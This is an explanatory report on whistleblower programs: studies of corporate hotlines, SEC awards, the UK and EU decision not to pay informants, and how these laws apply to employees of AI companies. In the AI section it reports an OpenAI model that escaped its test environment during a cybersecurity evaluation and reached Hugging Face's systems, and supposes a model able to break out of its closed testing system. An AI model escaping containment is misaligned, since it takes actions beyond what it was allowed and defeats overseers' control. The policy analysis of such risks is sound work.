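The companies that opposed the rules said they had good internal systems to protect. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2017), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions*, tested this claim. They matched companies that had signed comment letters to others of similar size in the same industry, and scored each company's whistleblowing program out of 18 based on its published code of ethics. In the 2014 draft that Wiedman sent to Ontario, the 188 lobbying companies averaged 9.1 points and the matched companies averaged 10.8.

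The largest gap was in the hotline's independence from management. At a typical lobbying company, an outside firm answered the calls but passed the reports to managers instead of the board. The lobbying companies were less likely to promise anonymity or commit to following up on reports. Their chief executives were also more likely to chair the board (59 percent, compared with 48 percent), which makes it harder for directors to challenge them.

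A company's conduct may differ from what it promises in its code of ethics. The gap of 1.7 points is also modest, and some lobbying companies scored as high as any of the others. Still, the result is awkward for companies that had told the SEC their systems worked well.

The companies' fear may still have been sincere, since a company with a poor hotline has more reason to expect employees to report elsewhere once someone pays them to. But if employees avoid a hotline because the managers they want to complain about run it, the company can fix that without the SEC's help.

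Investors don't seem to have expected the rules to do the lobbying companies serious damage. US shares in general rose around the events that led to the program, and Baloria and colleagues measured how the lobbying companies' shares moved around 21 such events. When the main steps in passing Dodd-Frank were left out, these shares gained about 3.8 percent more than general market movements would predict, and the gain was larger at companies with weaker programs of their own. With all 21 events included, the gain shrank to 2.7 percent and could have been due to chance, though the lobbying companies still did significantly better than the matched ones.

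### What happens when someone contacts a hotline

In 2011 the SEC predicted that companies would improve their internal reporting systems to encourage employees to use them. Six years later Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, tested whether those systems worked. He drew a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized US companies and sent them four invented concerns through their websites or by email. One came from someone whose supervisor wanted to hold back invoices, which can make profits look higher. The others were about a favor for a local politician, a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who gave an account to employees who drank with the client.

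*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020) reports that a fifth of the companies had obstacles to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong website. About 10 percent did not respond in time. An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), gives more detail. One "anonymous" hotline accepted emails only from company accounts. At another company, an employee used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

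Companies with obstacles to reporting were, if anything, less likely to have the characteristics that predict weak financial controls. Soltes suggests that many hotlines worked at first and then broke without anyone noticing. But the 13 percent of companies that discouraged anonymous reports tended to have more past violations and a higher predicted risk of weak controls.

Companies that did reply gave inconsistent advice. Most asked for more information about the invoices, but one called the practice "a form of financial fraud" and another said it was "simply managing cash flow". The second answer can be correct if the company has already recorded the expense. Two companies sent the employee to human resources, which probably would not have known the answer. When asked about the politician's request to use the company's parking lot, 46 companies answered without asking for more details,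 and they split almost evenly between yes and no.

Soltes considers the claim that companies routinely ignore hotline reports exaggerated. His findings support this for whether companies reply, but he couldn't test whether they would investigate properly because he never supplied the details they asked for. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT who found that its hotline had received more than seven calls over two years about the same theft. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000, but it grew to more than $100,000. The sample also left out small companies, which have fewer compliance staff and might have done worse.

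### Hotline volume and lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of internal reports, covers nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts, according to the anti-corruption research center U4. Welch said in an interview on JD Supra that companies with robust reporting systems were also more profitable for their size.

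One explanation is that hotlines let companies fix problems before anyone sues. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The study can't fully separate the two. The link with profits makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, since a hotline by itself seems unlikely to affect profits much.

In *Advantages of a Whistleblower Reporting System*, Fox discloses that the data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and sponsored a podcast series about the study. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but NAVEX advertises results of this kind in stronger terms. On the web page for its *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation*, NAVEX promises "up to 46%" fewer negative news stories and fines lower by "as much as $8 million". "Up to" and "as much as" give customers the most favorable estimate but not the typical one. All the companies in the data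 were NAVEX customers, so the study compares heavily used hotlines with little-used ones and can't show what a company gains by buying a hotline.

Hotline totals are a very weak measure of financial fraud. In NAVEX's benchmark figures for 2016, which Soltes cites, 72 percent of reports fell under human resources and less than 2 percent under accounting, auditing and financial reporting. If that share held for all two million reports, fewer than 40,000 concerned accounting. That is fewer than three per company per year, across more than 1,000 companies and roughly 15 years of data. If a company lost half of its accounting reports to the SEC, its hotline total might fall by only 1 percent.

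### Why a busy hotline is hard to interpret

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that many reports need not mean many problems. They compare two families with a teenager, and ask which will cope better if only one teenager brings problems to the dinner table. The comparison works because both families have the same problems. Companies don't, so a count of internal reports has the same weakness as a count of exposed frauds:

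number of reports = number of problems employees notice × share of those problems they report

The table uses invented figures for four companies with 1,000 employees each.

| | Problems noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest company, trusted hotline | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Corrupt company, frightened staff | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Corrupt company, trusted hotline | 60 | 60% | 36 |
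| Honest company, hotline few people know about | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The first two companies look identical to a board that sees only the totals. The third looks the worst, although its directors have the best chance of finding out what is wrong. Wells Fargo's ethics line was probably closest to this case, since employees filed many reports while the sales targets kept producing more misconduct. The fourth company has met, or nearly met, the goal of zero reports that many executives mentioned to Stubben and Welch. They point out on NAVEX's website that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline. Few reports can also mean that employees think complaining is futile, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

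Even a trusted hotline does little good if the company barely punishes the wrongdoers it catches. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, examined systems with mild and hesitant punishment, which it describes as usual in practice. It warns that such systems can give the false impression that a company is following the rules.

A board can learn more from an anonymous survey that asks employees whether they have seen misconduct and whether they reported it. In the table, employees at the first company would say they had reported 60 percent of the misconduct they saw, and employees at the second only 20 percent. The board should also check whether complaints about a practice continue after the company has fired the people named in earlier complaints.

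## The UK and EU decision not to pay whistleblowers in finance

Britain's financial regulators studied the American award programs in 2013 and decided not to copy them. Instead, they required banks to improve their internal whistleblowing procedures and put a director in charge of them. The European Union also decided against rewards and relied on protecting whistleblowers. Since 2024, other British authorities have moved toward paying informants, but the Financial Conduct Authority has not.

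### The 2014 note

After the LIBOR scandal, a parliamentary commission on banking standards called for research into American incentives for whistleblowers. In autumn 2013, staff from the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, visited the SEC, the CFTC and the Justice Department. They reported their conclusions in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a seven-page note to a committee of MPs.

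The regulators' main claim was that awards would be unlikely to bring in more or better reports, because no American agency had seen a significant increase in either. This fairly described the early figures. SEC tips rose 8 percent, from 3,001 in FY2012, the program's first full year, to 3,238 in FY2013. But two years of data could not show that the program would fail, especially when the SEC had paid so few people that employees had little reason to expect an award. Tips were still growing in the SEC's next annual report (Barry and Richard, 2014). The regulators also went from finding no evidence of an effect to concluding that incentives "will not encourage whistleblowing".

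They overlooked a study by Dyck and colleagues, which was thin evidence but the best then available. It compared health care, where employees could often earn rewards, with other industries. In *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, Nyreröd recalls that his boss, the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo, was furious that the note cited no research and had him work on a reply. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2017) tried to separate the evidence on rewards from conjecture and from claims that the evidence contradicted.

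The regulators had several other objections, mostly without data.

| Objection | Data in the note | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Awards help only a tiny minority | A handful of US awards; under 1 percent of UK cases led to fines | About 1 percent of SEC tips earn an award |
| Opportunists would pass on rumors or malicious claims | None | Two people sent over 40 percent of SEC tips in FY2025, but larger qui tam rewards did not bring weaker suits |
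| Employees would bypass their employers | None | Larger qui tam rewards did not reduce internal complaints; nobody has measured the effect of SEC awards |
| Traders might entrap others to earn a reward | None | No systematic evidence |
| Courts might distrust paid witnesses | None | The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud, now favors payment |
| The system is complex and costly to run | None | The SEC's whistleblower office cost at most about $2,300 per tip |

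The last figure comes from Spagnolo and Nyreröd, who assumed that 30 staff all earned the SEC's top salary. Sanctions in whistleblower cases averaged about $60,500 per tip. They calculated that the program would cover its administrative costs even if the SEC would have obtained 90 percent of that money without whistleblowers.

This calculation leaves out the awards. If only 10 percent of the sanctions were additional, the gain would be $6,050 per tip. Because the SEC's minimum award is 10 percent of everything it collects, the awards alone could use up the gain. The estimate also omits the cost of investigating tips and the value of any fraud the program deters. It answers the complaint about running the office but doesn't show whether the public gains overall.

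An award that few people receive can still persuade many employees to report, because they decide whether to report before they know how the case will end. This weakens the objection that few people benefit. A more serious difficulty is that the FCA deals with most reports through supervision, which produces no fines to fund awards.

The regulators also disliked paying people for doing what was arguably their duty, since approved staff at financial firms already had to be open with regulators. But despite that duty, apparently no one had told the FSA about the LIBOR traders' requests. A reward law can also exclude people whose job is to report misconduct, as the SEC's rules mostly do for compliance staff.

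British attitudes were another reason not to pay whistleblowers. The regulators wrote that payments in the millions would be a big change in policy norms, and Woods (2018), the head of the PRA, cited local norms again when American and European campaigners challenged the note. Nyreröd points out that British authorities rewarded informers from the eighth century until 1951, though Parliament's decision to stop is also part of British tradition.

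Every British organization the regulators consulted opposed rewards. One was the British Bankers' Association, whose opinion deserves little weight after its handling of LIBOR. The objections from groups representing whistleblowers deserve more weight. These groups wanted better protection for everyone instead of large payments for a few, although a country can offer both.

Some of the note's critics have overstated their case. *Revisiting Old Arguments Against Whistleblower Awards as UK Reconsiders Their Implementation* (2024), on the University of Oxford's law blog, concludes that the data "disproves" the main criticisms of awards. The data make several of those criticisms look weak, but the evidence on deterrence is only indirect.

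### Protection under British law

British workers already had a retaliation claim under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that she is disclosing a crime, a breach of the law or certain dangers, and that the disclosure is in the public interest. She can tell her employer or a "prescribed person", an outside body on an official list that includes the FCA. Unlike Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law applies whether or not her employer is a listed company. If she wins at an employment tribunal, her compensation is not capped.

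Proving why a whistleblower lost her job can be harder in Britain than in the United States. Suppose Dana works in London and would have kept her job if her manager hadn't taken five points off her score for reporting the bad loans. Under Section 806, it would be enough that her report contributed to the dismissal. A British tribunal would find the dismissal automatically unfair if the report was the only or main reason for it, but might decide that the main reason was the rest of her score. She could bring a separate claim over the deduction, and the test for that claim is easier.

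She would also normally pay her own lawyer even if she won, whereas a successful Section 806 claimant recovers her legal costs. Unlimited compensation is therefore less generous than it sounds, particularly if her salary is modest and her case is complicated.

Whistleblowing claims at employment tribunals have risen sharply, according to *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026). Experts disagree on whether the rise reflects greater confidence in the law, worse corporate governance or AI tools that make complaints quicker to prepare.

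### The whistleblowers' champion

Instead of paying rewards, the FCA and PRA introduced rules on how firms handle whistleblowing. Since March 2016, larger banks, major investment firms and insurers have had to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, normally a non-executive director, to oversee the independence and effectiveness of the firm's reporting system. Since September 2016, these firms have also had to accept concerns from anyone, report to the board every year, and tell the FCA if they lose a tribunal case to a whistleblower.

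The rules require firms to tell British staff that they can go directly to the regulators, and to state in settlement agreements that nothing in them prevents a protected disclosure. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses the same problem, but it leaves the regulator to find and punish firms that omit this exception from their contracts.

These duties apply to firms. City AM's *As the FCA and PRA bring in new whistleblowing rules* noted at the time that employees with no separate duty to disclose wrongdoing could still decide for themselves whether to report. The regulators were relying on people to speak up if a senior person was responsible for making it safe.

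### What happens to reports to the FCA

Reports to the FCA and its predecessor rose from 138 in 2007–08 to 1,340 in 2014–15, according to Professional Security's *whistle blower rules*. This nearly tenfold increase happened without awards, so growth in SEC tips doesn't prove that awards work. It also came before the 2016 rules introduced whistleblowers' champions at firms. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) gives 1,375 reports for the latest year, only 3 percent more than in 2014–15. The FCA describes a 22 percent rise over the previous year as a sign of trust, but the longer record provides little evidence that the 2016 rules increased reporting.

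The table shows what the FCA did with the cases it closed. The first column is from the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25*, except for the numbers of new reports and closed cases, which are calculated from the later report. The last column uses the FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q2* (2026) and the breakdown in Chmiel's *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* (2026).

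| | April 2024 to March 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reports | about 1,130 | 1,375 | 333 |
| Cases closed | 1,763 | 1,252 | 395 |
| Significant action | 81 (5%) | 59 (5%) | 56 (14%) |
| Lesser action | 827 (47%) | 464 (37%) | 114 (29%) |

Significant action includes taking enforcement action, restricting a firm or ordering an independent expert to review it. Lesser action includes visiting the firm or asking it for information. In most of the remaining cases, the FCA says the report informed its work, but outsiders cannot check this.

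In the spring of 2026, the FCA took significant action in almost as many cases as in all of the previous year. Chmiel cautions that the share of cases leading to any direct action was about the same as a year earlier. The FCA also counts cases rather than investigations, so one investigation of a firm with many complainants could account for several cases. The FCA does not name the firms or give case details.

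The figures also don't cover how the FCA treats whistleblowers. Simon Andriesz, a former managing director at the brokerage BGC, accused British and American authorities of failing to hold the firm to account or protect him from retaliation. The FCA had apologized to him for giving misleading information about how he could qualify for protection (Norman, 2026, *We have to take difficult decisions with whistleblowers, says FCA boss*). After Andriesz died in September 2026, a group of MPs called for an independent investigation into the FCA's handling of whistleblowers (Law360, *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked*).

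The FCA is reviewing whether it met its legal duties and followed its own procedures in the case. It plans to report in spring 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Expands Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026). The misleading information matters whatever the review finds, because a country that offers whistleblowers protection instead of money relies on employees knowing when they are protected.

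### Barclays' chief executive looks for a letter writer

The new British rules had an early test at Barclays. In June 2016, a member of its board received an anonymous letter criticizing the recruitment of a senior executive and the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley. Staley thought the letter was an unfair personal attack on a colleague and asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written it. Compliance told him this was inappropriate, and the search stopped. The next month he asked again, mistakenly believing that he now had clearance. The security staff got help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the writer.

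In early 2017 an employee raised concerns about the search. The board then learned of it, and Barclays informed the regulators. In May 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he had lacked integrity, and he kept his job. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000.

The internal system worked in part. Compliance initially gave the right advice, and an employee later used the bank's procedures to report the chief executive. But when Staley renewed his request, the security department carried it out, and the board did not find out for months. Appointing a whistleblowers' champion does little to prevent staff from following such orders from a chief executive.

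The fine was about 15 percent of Staley's £4.2 million pay for 2016. Unlike the SEC's fines on companies under Rule 21F-17, it showed that regulators would punish a chief executive personally. But an employee deciding whether to write an anonymous letter would also notice that he kept his job. New York's state banking regulator fined Barclays $15 million over the affair in December 2018. The British regulators did not fine the bank but required it to report to them on its whistleblowing arrangements.

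### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The European Commission also considered rewards and rejected them. According to Nyreröd, the Commission warned in its 2018 assessment that payment could make whistleblowing look like "a commercial transaction" and discredit whistleblowers in general. The people it consulted, including whistleblowers, opposed EU-wide rewards. The Commission also mentioned that people in some countries distrust informers because of those countries' political history. Nyreröd replies that dictatorships also used tax collectors and police for bad ends, and democracies still employ both.

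The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in October 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including financial services. Employers with at least 50 workers, and many smaller financial firms, must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. Public authorities have similar deadlines, but can take six months to respond in justified cases. A worker can report to an authority without first telling her employer. She can also go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, and in some emergencies.

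The directive also reverses the burden of proof. A worker has to show that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, such as losing her job. The court then presumes the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it acted for other, justified reasons. If Dana worked in Paris, she would not need to obtain the score sheet to show why she was dismissed. On this point, EU law is more generous than Section 806 or British law.

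The directive neither requires nor forbids rewards. Another EU law, the Market Abuse Regulation, expressly lets member states pay for information about insider dealing and market manipulation. The information must be new and lead to a sanction, and the informant must not already have had a duty to report it. This last condition addresses the objection to paying people for doing their duty in the British note, which came three months after the EU adopted the regulation in April 2014.

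No EU member state has built a financial award program on the American scale. Hungary and Slovakia pay people who report price-fixing cartels, but according to Spagnolo and Nyreröd, the reward is 1 percent of the fine, capped at about €160,000 in Hungary and €100,000 in Slovakia. They doubt that such small sums will increase reporting.

Many governments were also slow to adopt the directive. The deadline was December 17, 2021, and in January 2022 the Commission began proceedings against 24 of the 27 member states for missing it. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay and imposed smaller penalties on four other countries. Poland's law took effect only in September 2024. The Commission reported in 2024 that every country had adopted the main provisions, but that many had gaps in areas such as the conditions for protection.

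In 2025 the Commission consulted the public for a fuller evaluation of the directive. Some national laws are so new that even good data would show little about their effect on fraud, which can take years to surface. In *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Nyreröd and Spagnolo doubted that the directive would achieve its aim of improving the enforcement of EU law.

They also described the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company. Its shares fell from €104 to below €2 in nine days in June 2020 after it admitted that it could not find $2 billion. People had accused it of suspect accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016, and the German regulator had investigated the accusers for market manipulation. As with LIBOR, the authorities had been warned. Rewards might have produced better evidence from inside the company, but the regulator would still have had to be willing to look at it.

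### Britain begins to pay

In early 2024, Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), called for Britain to pay whistleblowers. In its five-year strategy, the agency promised to explore incentives, and in its 2025–26 plan it promised to push for progress, according to Ropes & Gray's *The FCA's 2024/2025 Annual Report on whistleblowing is out*. The SFO's support matters because its own prosecutions would suffer if juries distrusted paid witnesses. Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggest avoiding that problem in cartel cases by rewarding the first informant and having a different, unpaid insider testify.

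Opinion outside government has shifted too. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) concluded from American and Canadian experience that rewards had increased reporting by insiders. The charity Protect, under its former name, ran a 2013 inquiry that opposed rewards. It now accepts that there may be arguments for them in financial regulation, according to RUSI's *Reframing the UK Debate on Financial Crime Whistleblower Rewards*.

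Two British authorities already pay whistleblowers. The Competition and Markets Authority rewards people who report cartels, and in 2023 it raised its maximum payment from £100,000 to £250,000. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), launched a much larger scheme in November 2025. Informants can receive between 15 and 30 percent of the tax HMRC collects because of their information, excluding penalties and interest, if it collects at least £1.5 million. Unlike the SEC, HMRC is not obliged to pay.

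The difference in scale matters to someone risking a career. A 15 percent chance of the competition authority's maximum reward would be worth £37,500 to Dana on average. The same chance of an HMRC reward of 20 percent on £10 million in tax would be worth £300,000, before allowing for delay and legal fees. Only the HMRC reward would cover the $200,000 she stood to lose on average from retaliation in the earlier example.

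The HMRC scheme also weakens the argument that payments in the millions don't fit British policy. An accountant who exposes a company's tax evasion can now hope for a very large reward, but she would get nothing for telling the FCA that the same company is deceiving its investors. The FCA says it discussed possible changes to whistleblowing law with Parliament and industry experts in 2025–26, but it has not announced a plan to pay whistleblowers.

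### Comparing Britain with the United States

The SEC received about 15,000 tips in FY2025, excluding those from the two people who send so many, compared with the FCA's 1,375 reports in 2025–26. The United States has about five times as many people as the UK, so the SEC received roughly twice as many per head. Crediting the awards with this difference would be a mistake, because many SEC tips come from investors and other outsiders, including some abroad, and the FCA also supervises insurers and consumer lenders, which the SEC does not.

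Penalties differ even more. The FCA imposed fines of about £176 million in 2024. If all those cases had started with a whistleblower, awards at American rates would have totaled £18 million to £53 million. A British award program would therefore offer less than the SEC's unless fines rose or the government paid from another source. American whistleblowers can also more easily find lawyers who work for a share of the award, partly because the US pays awards.

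A simple comparison of the two countries therefore can't isolate what payment adds, but it does show that a regulator can receive a growing number of reports without paying for them. It also shows that strong legal rights don't guarantee competent handling of reports.

HMRC's scheme is a better test because it changed the rewards but not the tax authority or the courts. If HMRC published or shared the figures, researchers could compare tips about large tax losses with tips about losses too small to qualify, before and after November 2025. The competition authority has refused to release data on its own rewards, saying it needs to protect informants, although yearly totals would not identify anyone.

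## Applying the record to employees of AI companies

Financial whistleblower laws already cover some employees of AI companies. If an AI company misleads investors about its finances or the safety of its products, an employee can take the evidence to the SEC and may earn an award, whether or not the company is listed. After she reports to the SEC, the Dodd-Frank Act protects her from retaliation. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects internal reports, but mainly at listed companies and their contractors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so Section 806 now covers its employees.

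Suppose Dana tests models for a listed AI company. She finds that a new model can break out of the closed system used for testing, and her managers plan to release it anyway. If the company's annual report says it never releases a model that fails this test, she can reasonably believe that the company is misleading investors, and Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects her. If the company has told investors nothing about such tests, it may well not have broken any securities law, and Section 806 probably won't help her. Securities law therefore protects employees better at companies that make more specific promises to investors.

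In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. The law protects federal civil servants who report a "substantial and specific" danger even when no law has been broken, but it doesn't protect most private employees who do the same.

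### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

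In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under Rule 21F-17. They said its agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up whistleblower awards. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

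If the complaint described OpenAI's terms accurately, they closely resembled terms the SEC had penalized at other companies. But the SEC has not announced a case against OpenAI. It rarely says when it drops an inquiry, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the complaint, is still looking into it or never opened an inquiry.

A fine might not have mattered much to OpenAI. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, the fine would have had to cover nearly 2,000 improper agreements to equal the equity that Kokotajlo alone had at stake. A company could also comply with Rule 21F-17 by adding an exception for the SEC to its agreements, and still forbid employees to warn anyone else about a dangerous model.

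### The new laws and bills

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists five co-sponsors from both parties. In its announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office said AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage reports to the government. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

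In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. But the Senate voted 50 to 46 in a failed attempt to bring its version of that bill to the floor. POGO reported in September that negotiations with the House might proceed on the committee's text alone, without a floor vote on adding the amendment. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft, has its own section on retaliation.

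Senators also discussed a broader AI safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted the talks. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In a letter to the Senate that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups that want strict AI laws cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but left whistleblower protection out of their minimum requirements.

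California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

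| | Federal bill | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers that break no law | Covered, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Catastrophic risks only, and only for some employees | Covered by the state's general whistleblower law | Not covered, but the AI Act makes more dangers illegal |
| Internal reports | Protected | Protected; large developers need an anonymous channel | Protected | Protected; most employers need a channel |
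| Burden of proof | Contributing factor | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the employer | Ordinary employment-law test | Court presumes retaliation |
| Contracts | Not enforceable against a whistleblower | Developers may not make contracts that prevent protected reports | No AI-specific rule | Member states must punish attempts to hinder reports |
| Who receives outside reports | Existing agencies and Congress | Attorney General or a federal authority | Public bodies; a new AI office will enforce the RAISE Act | National authorities and the AI Office |
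| Payment | None | None | None | None |

#### The federal bill

The bill copies much of Section 806, including the reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal reports and the contributing-factor test. It offers double back pay, as Dodd-Frank does, but also keeps claims out of forced arbitration, which Dodd-Frank does not do.

The bill's most important addition is protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger without defining an appropriate response. An employee may therefore have to prove both that the danger exists and that the company handled it badly. Wells Fargo, for example, could have argued that dismissing a thousand employees a year was an appropriate response to fake accounts.

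The bill also omits any equivalent of Rule 21F-17. Its protection stops a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against someone who has already made a protected report, which does little for an employee who reads the agreement and stays silent. According to Sayidali and two colleagues, the GAO found in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reporting even when unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. The three also helped write the analysis of the bill, and Koch runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the SEC's experience supports them on this point.

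AI companies often let independent organizations examine a model before release, sometimes without paying them. The bill also may not protect these outside testers from the AI company, because their contract is with their own organization. Gitau and colleagues compare them to the mutual fund advisers in *Lawson*, whom the Supreme Court protected although they worked for a contractor, and propose covering anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

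#### California's SB 53

SB 53 copies more of the financial model than the federal bill does. *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) bars a developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This ban resembles Rule 21F-17, though "prevents" may be narrower than the SEC's "impede". For example, a clause requiring employees to notify the company before contacting the government wouldn't necessarily prevent a report, but it would remove their anonymity.

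The law requires large developers to give employees monthly updates on anonymous internal reports and to send the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Developers do not have to send a report to an executive who is accused in it. Wells Fargo's directors, by contrast, received complaint figures deep inside long audit packages.

California's SB 53 protects few employees who report a danger that breaks no law. To qualify, an employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. The danger must also be a "catastrophic risk", which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a person directs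 a model to carry out, however destructive.

SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who warns that a model could kill 40 people unless the company has also broken the law. That may often be the case, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Any employee can report a breach, so SB 53's transparency rules may protect more warnings than its provision on catastrophic risk.

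Late amendments weakened the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that they narrowed who was eligible, and a California State Assembly analysis confirms that they removed contractors. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty for retaliation is $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the lower limit for a "large" developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a much greater threat, particularly because a court can order the company to keep her on during the case.

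#### New York

Unlike California, New York removed protections for employees, contractors and subcontractors from its RAISE Act in a 2026 amendment, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for the loss of the section, because it already covers contractors and dangers that are not illegal. LawAI notes that a threat of significant harm to even one person can be enough to qualify. But the general law lacks the contributing-factor test, and it usually requires an employee to try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body.

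#### The European Union

The EU broadens what employees can report by making more dangers illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so an employee who thinks her company is ignoring such a risk can often report it as a breach of the law. The EU Whistleblower Directive also covers contractors and people who help a whistleblower.

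In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an encrypted online channel where people can report breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. AI specialists receive the reports. Protection against retaliation came later, so someone who used the channel in its first months depended heavily on anonymity. Researchers in California can use the channel too, but they would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

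### Who would act on a warning?

The LIBOR and Wells Fargo cases showed that a warning can fail because acting on it isn't the recipient's job, and California may repeat this mistake. Companies send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but employees' warnings of catastrophic risks go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. An employee could follow this procedure and still reach nobody able to stop a release. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken a law, that the emergency office can't clearly compel a company to change its behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

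New York's new AI office may do better because it will be inside the Department of Financial Services, which is used to investigating large companies and fined Barclays over its chief executive's attempt to find out who wrote an anonymous letter. The office will also need to know how to read a model's test results, which experience with banks does not teach.

### How AI differs from finance

#### The fines are small

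At the SEC's maximum rate of 30 percent, SB 53's largest penalty for one violation, $1 million, would produce an award of $300,000, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation, $3 million, would produce one of $900,000. But a $1 million fine is too small to meet the SEC's threshold for an award. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would receive no award, because there would be no fine to base it on.

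Europe's fines are large enough to fund awards. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $150 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. But with so few leading developers, fines would probably be rare, and one large award could empty a small fund, a risk the CFTC has faced.

#### Employees have more to lose

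Before Anthropic went public, its engineers' median pay was about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Employees receive their shares gradually, and while a company is private they can often sell them only when it allows them to. An employee who loses her job may therefore lose much more than her salary.

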